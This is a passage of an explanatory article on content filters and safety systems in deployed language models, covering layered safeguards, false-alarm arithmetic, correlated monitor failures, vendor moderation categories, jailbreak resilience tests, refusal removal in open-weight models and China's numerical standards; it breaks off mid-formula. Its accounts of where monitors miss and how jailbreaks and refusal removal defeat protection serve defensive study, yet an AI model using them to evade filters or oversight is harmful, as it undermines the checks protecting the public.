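# Adequacy of content filters and safety systems in deployed language models

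## The layers of a safety system and what it means for them to be adequate

Content filters and safety systems are the measures companies use to stop people from doing harm with a language model. Products built on language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of this use is harmless, but some people ask for malware, help with a biological weapon or sexual images of someone they know, and some people in distress ask how to hurt themselves.

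A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, from how a company trains it to closing a user's account. The most familiar kind is the classifier, or filter, a smaller automated system that checks whether a message falls in a forbidden category. Large developers run several safeguards at once because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts, concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from giving users instructions for crimes. Because any system can fail, judging whether one is adequate requires knowing something about its parts and doing simple arithmetic.

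### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone pastes a web server's source code into a chat window and asks for a program that breaks into any machine running it. The person may be a criminal or a security tester hired by the server's owner. Such a request is dual use, meaning that the same answer can serve legitimate or harmful ends. The text alone often does not show which the person intends.

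Refusal training, the oldest safeguard, takes place months before a user sends a request. The developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them or for answering only the safe part. Developers also train against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past safeguards. Because the trained model processes the whole conversation, its refusal can depend on everything the user has written so far. The main weakness, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, which leaves them behind anyone who finds a new one. Developers can also make refusals stricter for some users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's capabilities and safeguards, describes a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts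 it considers risky.

An input filter checks the request itself. It can block the request or trigger a milder response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message, to steer the answer away from harm. Another option is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company does this when a filter flags a request to its model Claude Fable 5. But an input filter has no access to the answer, and a request as open as "review this code" could produce a list of untidy variable names or reveal a serious security hole.

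As the model processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. They carry information about the content of the text and what may come next. An activation classifier, or probe, is a small program that classifies text using these numbers instead of the words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's experience, points out that probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a probe with about 350,000 adjustable parameters to a model of roughly 500 billion. They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, and it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their cybersecurity test. A separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on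 one extra processor slowed the system's output by only 0.6%. The harmless sessions in this test were deliberately hard, so the 5% limit is not an estimate of the false alarm rate on everyday traffic, where 5% would be far too high.

A probe can act before the user sees anything harmful. In OpenAI's system, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and the answer then resumes or ends. Probes are fragile, however, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that those trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

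The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Text can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the question that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore describes a filter, built for Anthropic's models, that judges each stretch of the answer together with the request. An output filter can stop an answer partway through, but the user may already have the first part unless the developer holds text back until the filter has cleared it, which adds delay.

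After a conversation ends, the developer can still review the logs, though it can't take back answers the model has already given. Time matters less at this stage, so Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline than it runs in real time. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses each account's summaries together to find misuse that shows only across many conversations.

It can, however, lead to action against the account. OpenAI says this may include extra monitoring, a stricter configuration, loss of access to the most sensitive capabilities, suspension or a ban. It acknowledges that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". Such enforcement is even less precise when the account belongs to an app with thousands of users, so OpenAI lets the app attach an identifier to each user's traffic, which allows a penalty to apply to one person.

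The last layer is trusted access, in which a company loosens its filters for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of partners in defensive cybersecurity. The hired tester with the web server belongs in such a programme. To get the same access, the criminal would have to deceive the company about who he is or take over a tester's account. OpenAI plans for the threat of compromised accounts among its trusted users.

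### Misses and false alarms

Every one of these layers can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a harmful request that a filter lets through, and a false positive is a harmless request that it blocks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of automated monitors, turns the two errors into rates:

- miss rate = missed harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases
- false alarm rate = wrongly flagged harmless cases ÷ all harmless cases

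A filter's detection rate is measured over harmful requests and its false-positive rate over harmless ones, so when harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter catches 99 dangerous requests and misses one, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,100 flagged requests are dangerous.

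In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *cb* ÷ (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at one in 100,000, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on *f*. A perfect catch rate would add only one real alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of its value in the example. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects network intruders. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), people in that field still have no clear idea of what a low false alarm rate is.

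By the same formula, a published score can be misleading if dangerous requests are more common in the test than in real use. If 8% of requests were dangerous, the filter in the example would be right in about 99% of its alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's misbehaviour before it happens, uses that 8% figure, taken from an estimate of how often users send malicious queries. Even at that rate, no monitor it tested met the lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of the bad cases while being right in at least 70% of its alarms. The true base rate of requests for help with a weapon of mass destruction must be far below 8%.

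Real filters for such harms operate in the same range as the example. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At 10 million requests a day, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000.

How a company can reasonably respond to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. If it banned an account at every alarm in the example, it would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. It is more sensible to check the flagged requests again with a slower and better classifier. The base rate among the 10,100 flagged requests is about one in 100, compared with one in 100,000 among all requests. A second classifier that catches 99% of the real cases and clears 99% of the others would therefore leave about 200 alarms, half of them real. This is the reasoning behind two-stage filtering, which both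 Anthropic and OpenAI use. The 99% for harmless requests is optimistic, since the requests that reach the second check already look suspicious.

A miss rate for single requests can also mislead, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Suspending or banning the account lowers these odds by preventing further attempts. Repeated alarms are also much stronger evidence of misuse than a single one, though less so for a biologist or security researcher whose ordinary work sets off the filter every day. How much one success matters depends on the harm. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through because it hypothesizes that someone building a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

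### What a second layer is worth

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for stacking several imperfect safeguards so that misuse must get past all of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain it with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

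The value of using several layers depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. But if the output filter misses half of what the input filter missed, 5% get past both. Testing each filter separately would not reveal the difference, because each would score 90% in either case.

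Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that passes both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each miss 10%, the share that both miss is 1% plus ρ times 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and at a correlation of 1 the second layer adds nothing. Correlation makes a much larger difference with more layers. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

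There is little reason to expect the layers of a safety system to fail independently. Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested that assumption and found that it did not hold. The paper also cites a finding that when language models from different vendors err on the same case, they give the same wrong answer more often than not, so buying a filter from another company does not guarantee that it will catch what the first system misses.

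In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) compared seven monitors, some reading text and some reading activations. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Out of 344 harmful requests that the model answered, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats, compared with 1% for the single monitor. When Karne allowed the single monitor to flag 1.8% as well, it missed 116 harmful requests, eight more than the pair.

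Safety layers fail on some of the same requests, partly because some harmful requests are hard for any detector to recognise. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model, and found that differences in how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful content explained much of the overlap. Attackers can increase the overlap by searching for weaknesses the layers share. Developers can try to reduce it. For example, OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

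Stacking filters still helps. In the 5% case, the output filter halves the number of dangerous requests that get through. But stacking also increases false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, and seldom the same ones, together block nearly 0.2%, or about 20,000 requests a day in the earlier example. The combined rate can also be higher than expected. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of their harmless test prompts, although separate measurements of each layer had suggested 60%.

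### When the system is enough

How much a miss matters depends on uplift, which is the help a model gives towards causing harm beyond what the person could get from other sources. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak, with the same output, would score zero on Anthropic's severity scale because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

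Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests that were probably harmless anyway, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across most forbidden requests in a domain. It is the worst kind because a weapon project may need fifty separate answers, and a person with a universal jailbreak does not have to find a new way past the safeguards for each one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type. Both companies aim to make them slow and expensive to find.

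A safety system is adequate if the remaining risk is acceptable, given what the model can do and who is likely to try to misuse it, and the burden on legitimate users is tolerable. A system can meet this standard even if it doesn't stop all misuse.

The word "acceptable" in that definition is vague. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" before the company releases a model, but gives no number. Developers' safety frameworks commonly call for an analysis of the risk left after safeguards, or for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, unlike standards in aviation or nuclear power, these frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk. The people who decide what is acceptable often work for the company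 that wants to release the model.

Whether a safety system is adequate depends on the remaining risk, which is roughly the number of serious attempts, times the share that gets through, times the harm that each success adds. A filter that was adequate for one model can therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if it is just as accurate. The filter in the worked example misses one attempt a day. If the model's best answer is no better than a web search, those misses add almost no harm. But according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. With that model, the same 365 misses a year could do far more harm.

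The other two factors tend to rise as well. A stronger model draws more capable attackers, and Anthropic called Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". The share that gets through can grow because a new model handles longer and stranger inputs than those the developer used to tune the old filter. A probe can't be reused on a new model at all because activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each one. Uplift can also fall, once weaker, freely available models can do what a filter was meant to block, and the filter may then be stricter than the risk justifies.

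Safety systems also burden legitimate users, and companies impose some of this burden on purpose. Anthropic uses the term safety margin for probably harmless requests that its filters block so that fewer harmful ones get through. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately wanted. An average false alarm rate doesn't show which users are affected most. If security professionals sent 1% of the 10 million daily requests in the example and received half of the 10,000 false alarms, the filter would block one in twenty of their requests while most other users never noticed it. Security professionals help repair the flaws that attackers look for, so blocking their requests also reduces safety.

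Applying the definition to a particular product means asking four questions. Which harms does the system cover? A weapons filter, for example, does not help a user who is thinking of suicide. When the system detects a problem, does it refuse, switch to a weaker model, send the case to a human reviewer or only log it? Who tested the system against determined misuse, and how hard did they try? How much does the system hinder people who have a good reason to ask?

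## General-purpose moderation filters and the harms they look for

Most businesses that build a product on a language model use a general-purpose filter instead of training their own. A programmer can add such a filter to almost any model in an afternoon. A bank's help desk, a children's reading app and a dating site may all run the same classifier with different settings.

OpenAI offers a free moderation filter, which its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes as a classifier that checks text and images against 13 categories. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to models through their cloud platforms and supply filters with them. Microsoft sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon Web Services' *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct.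 Google's *Safety settings* lists harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content for its Gemini models. Meta publishes its filter, Llama Guard 4, for anyone to download and run.

### What the filters cover

The hazard list from MLCommons, an association that develops shared tests for AI systems, is the closest thing to a common reference. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the filter's first 13 categories follow that list, and Meta added a fourteenth for attacks on the tools a model uses to run code. The table compares the main MLCommons hazards with the other four companies' categories.

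| MLCommons hazard | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Violence; illicit/violent | Violence | Violence; misconduct | Dangerous content |
| Hate | Hate; hate/threatening | Hate and fairness | Hate | Hate speech |
| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexual | Sexual | Sexually explicit |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual/minors (text only); separate image classifier | Part of sexual | No separate category | Fixed filter with no off switch |
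| Suicide and self-harm | Three categories: general, intent, instructions | Self-harm | No separate category | Part of dangerous content |
| Indiscriminate weapons | No separate category; illicit/violent is closest | Part of violence | No separate category; misconduct is closest | Part of dangerous content |
| Non-violent crimes | Illicit | No category | Misconduct | Part of dangerous content |
| Privacy | No category | Separate control for personal data | Separate tool that redacts personal data | Fixed filter for personal data |

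The MLCommons list also includes defamation, specialised advice (medical, legal or financial), intellectual property and false information about elections, which the other companies mostly leave out or handle with separate tools. Llama Guard 4 looks for them, but Meta recommends more complex systems where defamation, intellectual property or elections matter a great deal, because judging them can require up-to-date facts. For example, a filter cannot tell from the wording alone whether a rumour about a politician is true. All four companies in the table cover bullying, but MLCommons has no separate hazard for it. Chinese rules use another list of risks.

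The same word may cover different harms in different filters' lists. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury. In an example from *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 out of 1 for violence. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers only answers that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes, which a war film need not do. AWS's category covers glorification of violence and threats. The difference matters most for weapons. A chemistry answer that would help someone make a nerve agent depicts no violence, so a filter for violent subject matter could pass it while flagging a history lesson.

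Coverage also depends on whether the content is text or an image. OpenAI's classifier checks images for violence, sexual content and self-harm, but not for hate, harassment, illicit advice or sexual content involving minors. For an image sent without text, it returns a score of 0 in every category it can't check, which a careless developer could read as "safe". OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child abuse images to this classifier and offers approved organisations a separate one.

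### Scores from a fixed list

OpenAI and the cloud platforms define the categories of harm before training their moderation filters. They then gather examples, have people label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI uses real traffic with identifying details removed, labels from experts, and synthetic examples. Some synthetic examples direct the same insult at either a group of people or an object such as a blanket, so that the model learns to treat only the insult to the group as hateful.

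An application sends the filter a message and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The filter flags any category whose score is high enough. For example, it flagged a frame from a war film for violence but not for graphic violence, where the frame scored 0.38.

The business then decides whether to block the message, send it to a human reviewer, take action against the account or do nothing. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically based on a score, partly because a model's polite refusal can set off the filter by mentioning the thing it refuses to help with. Another difficulty is that when an application displays the answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete. OpenAI also keeps updating the classifier, so a business may need to adjust a cut-off it chose earlier.

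A score can express how likely content is to be harmful or how severe the harm would be, and these two measures can rank the same content differently. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, although many people would consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. The Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, blocks by probability alone. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes blocking by confidence, whereas Microsoft grades severity as safe, low, medium or high.

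Microsoft rates the severity of the text, not the danger the writer is in. Its example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. By default, Microsoft filters text at medium severity and above, so this message goes through. That is probably right, because blocking it would cut off someone asking for help. But a business that wants to notice such users needs another signal, such as OpenAI's category for people who say they intend to harm themselves.

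### Moving the threshold

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample program that tells a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The program uses the strictest setting, and the filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31, both rated medium. This is a false positive, because Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual and the insults are aimed at the universe. If the developer blocked only high scores, the filter would allow this answer, but it would also allow every real threat it rated medium.

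To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose a chat service receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harassment, and the developer chooses among Google's three settings for blocking messages by their probability of being harmful.

| Setting | Probability levels it blocks | Harassment caught | Harassment missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block few | High | 60 | 40 | 10 |
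| Block some | High and medium | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Block most | High, medium and low | 95 | 5 | 500 |

Moving from "block few" to "block some" catches 25 more abusive messages and blocks 90 more harmless ones, or fewer than four harmless messages for each additional abusive one. The next step catches only ten more abusive messages and blocks another 400 harmless ones, or forty for each. When a filter's scores for harmful and harmless messages overlap, catching more harmful messages at some point means blocking more harmless ones, and choosing a different threshold can't remove this trade-off. The last step might be acceptable for a children's app, but it would be unacceptable for a domestic violence helpline, because its users have to describe violence to get help.

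The names of the settings make mistakes easy. On Amazon's platform, a filter strength of "High" blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful. On Microsoft's, a threshold of "High" flags only the most severe content, so it lets the most through. Microsoft's documentation nevertheless labels that setting "Most restrictive". An administrator who relied on that label to tighten the filter would loosen it instead.

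Defaults differ too. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models' own training enough for most uses. Microsoft turns its filters on and lets only approved customers turn them off. But in Microsoft's system, the filter settings of an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, completely replace those of the underlying model, so a business can remove protection by accident. If it filters its model for violence but gives the agent settings that cover only the user's messages and the final answer, nothing scans what passes between the agent and its tools.

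### Reading a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter with no fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains the design. A business using the filter writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it to the model with the content to judge. A gaming forum's policy might allow players to talk about killing each other's characters but not to threaten each other. The model writes out how the policy applies and then gives a label. The business can choose how much the model reasons.

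With this design, a developer can change a rule by editing a paragraph, whereas changing a fixed-list filter requires new labelled examples and retraining. A business can also cover problems that are on no vendor's list, such as fake reviews or cheating in a game. Llama Guard 4 falls between the two designs. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the filter takes in a description of each category along with the conversation, and developers can rewrite those descriptions. But Meta trained it on its own 14 categories, and it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any violated categories.

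Reasoning takes time and computing power, which OpenAI says makes it hard to run gpt-oss-safeguard on all the content on a large platform. For its in-house version, Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content worth examining, and sometimes runs the reasoner in the background while the user carries on. The monitoring around GPT-6 Astra also includes a safety reasoner.

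The written reasoning helps a human reviewer understand a decision, but it is not a reliable record of that decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

A filter that follows written instructions must also ignore any instructions inside the content it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the operator's instructions when its two safeguard models worked as chatbots, which is not their intended use. The larger model kept following the operator's instructions in 73% of cases, compared with 78% for the general model from which OpenAI built it. The smaller one did so in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for its own base model. Although the test did not measure filtering, the results are a reason to check for the same weakness before relying on either model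 to judge hostile text.

### How accurate they are

Companies measure their filters differently. OpenAI reports the area under the precision–recall curve for its moderation model. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches. The area summarises precision across all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.95 for sexual content and 0.88 for violence, but only 0.75 for illicit advice, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. Part of the difference may come from the test set, since this measure tends to be lower for categories with few harmful examples. OpenAI published the figures in June 2026 but ran the tests in September 2024, so they do not cover newer data.

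Meta reports Llama Guard 4's results at a single threshold. In its in-house test of English model answers, the filter caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The false alarm rate on everyday answers may be much lower, but a business can't know it without measuring its own traffic.

Across seven other languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), the share of harmful answers that Llama Guard 4 caught fell to 43%, and its false alarm rate fell to 3%. The filter flags both harmful and harmless answers less often outside English, as it would with a less strict threshold. A stricter threshold for those languages might recover some of the misses, but probably not all, because the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell, from 61% to 51%. The previous version of Llama Guard was slightly better at catching harmful content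 in the seven languages, so the newer model's gains were in English and in images.

Other companies say less about languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes support for up to 60 languages but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. OpenAI says its moderation model improved across 40 languages but also gives no figures. It published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from a general-knowledge exam, not a test of filtering. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. A model with that gap in general knowledge probably doesn't judge harmful content equally well in both languages.

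In the main test of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every one correctly. The larger model managed this 46% of the time and the smaller one 44%, compared with 43% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, and 52% for Safety Reasoner. These scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two ordinary moderation test sets, the safeguard models had F1 scores of about 83% and 80%, within two percentage points of Safety Reasoner.

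OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. A business with an unusual rule and no data would do better with gpt-oss-safeguard, but one that faces the same serious harm every day has reason to collect the examples needed to train a classifier.

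These figures are not comparable across filters, because the companies used different test sets and definitions of harm. Meta leaves competitors out of its results because a filter trained on one policy will look inaccurate when tested against another. Independent researchers can run several monitors on the same requests, as Karne did with seven. The best of them missed 44% of the harmful requests that the model had answered. Neither the vendors' tests nor Karne's suggest that one general filter in front of a model will stop nearly all harmful content.

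### Why ordinary tests say little about determined misuse

All these accuracy figures are averages over a fixed collection of messages, most of them written by people who were not trying to get past the filter being tested. A filter that catches 95% of a test set misses the other 5%, and an attacker needs to find only one kind of message that it misses and then keep using it. The test score measures how often the filter fails on ordinary messages, but it is almost no guide to how hard it is to find a kind of message that gets through.

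MLCommons has tried to measure the difference. Its AILuminate benchmark gives a system prompts that cover the hazards on its list and records the share of answers that break no rule. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, then repeated the exercise with widely known jailbreaks applied to the prompts, using the same automated judges. They define the resilience gap as

resilience gap = share of safe answers in the ordinary test − share of safe answers under attack.

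A system that answers safely 95% of the time in the ordinary test and 75% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary test.

The benchmark scores the answers of whole systems, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of a filter such as Llama Guard. It is also a draft, and MLCommons withholds the names of the models. Its limits mostly make the problem look smaller than it is. The underlying safety test uses only single exchanges in English, while a real attacker can switch languages or spread a request over a long conversation. The jailbreaks were also already public, so developers had a chance to defend against them that they wouldn't have with new ones.

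Meta acknowledges that prompt attacks may bypass Llama Guard 4, its general-purpose filter, and refers developers to a second model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, designed to detect them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists prompt attacks as a separate category, and Google and Microsoft also have prompt attack detectors.

### Open-weight models

A cloud platform can require some filtering when a business rents a model from it, but it can't require this of someone running an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Input and output filters, logs, account bans and trusted access are separate from the weights, so whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them. Llama Guard is useful to an honest business that runs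 an open model, but a criminal will leave it out.

Refusal training does travel with the weights, because it changes them. But people can change them again. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures how much protection disappears when they do. The researchers took Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tested each on two things: how many multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology it answered correctly, and how often it complied with dangerous biology requests. They multiplied the two:

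effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is the difference in a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate before and after someone removes its refusals. With refusals in place, the models tended to decline, so this product was low. Without them, compliance rose steeply and the product came close to the model's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a small model gets 40% of the questions right, a large one gets 80%, and removing refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The product rises from 2% to 38% for the small model and from 4% to 76% for the large one, so the gap is 36 percentage points for the small model and 72 for the large one. FAR.AI found that the gap also widened with size in the real models.

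Building a weapon takes much more than answering exam questions, and a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so the product overstates what a small model could contribute. The comparison still shows that a developer deciding whether to release weights cannot count refusals as protection and has to assess what the model could do if it did not refuse.

One response is to filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data before training starts, so that the model never learns the material. If this works, the model has no hidden knowledge for anyone to recover. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted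 up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The same study found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering the training data removes knowledge from a model but leaves it able to understand documents. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

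The method also does not suit every harm in the table. It makes most sense when the danger comes from specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need, as with some work on biological weapons. Writing a threat or a hateful message takes only ordinary language, and finding a security flaw takes general programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

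## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

China's government has set numerical thresholds for adequacy, whereas the vendors and businesses in the previous section choose their own, and the European Union's code of practice lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Before a Chinese company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's safety and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Two documents specify what the assessment should cover and which scores pass.

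TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, produced the earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect that November. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a service has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and other companies helped draft it.

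### Thirty-one risks

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" (8) | Subverting state power or the socialist system; harming national security, interests or image; separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
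| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; using someone's likeness without permission; damaging a person's reputation; damaging a person's honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
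| Failures in sensitive services such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but does not help the user |

Much of this overlaps with the MLCommons list, but the first group puts violence and terrorism alongside harm to the country's image. The Chinese list doesn't mention malware or weapons of mass destruction. In 2024, TC260 told companies to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for this, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction. Instructions for making a nerve agent could still count as a danger to national security or to someone's health, but a company could meet every minimum in the documents without asking its model any questions about weapons.

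### The tests

A company first compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the political group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It should update the list every week. The company uses keywords and classifiers to screen what users type and to check its training data and samples of the model's answers.

It then writes three banks of questions. One tests whether the model's answers are free of the 31 risks. Another contains questions the model must refuse, and the third contains questions it must answer, including ones about China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups. The tests use random samples from these banks and from the training data.

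| What the company tests | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to general test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

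The two documents agree on every figure in the table, but the 2025 standard has only the 90% mark in its main text and puts the other pass marks in an appendix of reference methods. It also relaxed one rule about users. In 2024, a company was supposed to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered three bad inputs in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company sets and announces its own limit.

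### A service that passes

A chatbot would only just pass if 100 of its 1,000 sampled answers contained one of the risks, it answered 15 of the 300 questions it must refuse, and it refused 15 of the 300 questions it must answer.

The chatbot gives a million answers a day. If everyday questions led to bad answers as often as the test questions do, it would give 100,000 bad answers a day. That is much too pessimistic, because the test questions concentrate on risky subjects and most people are asking about homework or recipes. A better estimate is

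bad answers per day = *N* × *s* × (1 − *q*),

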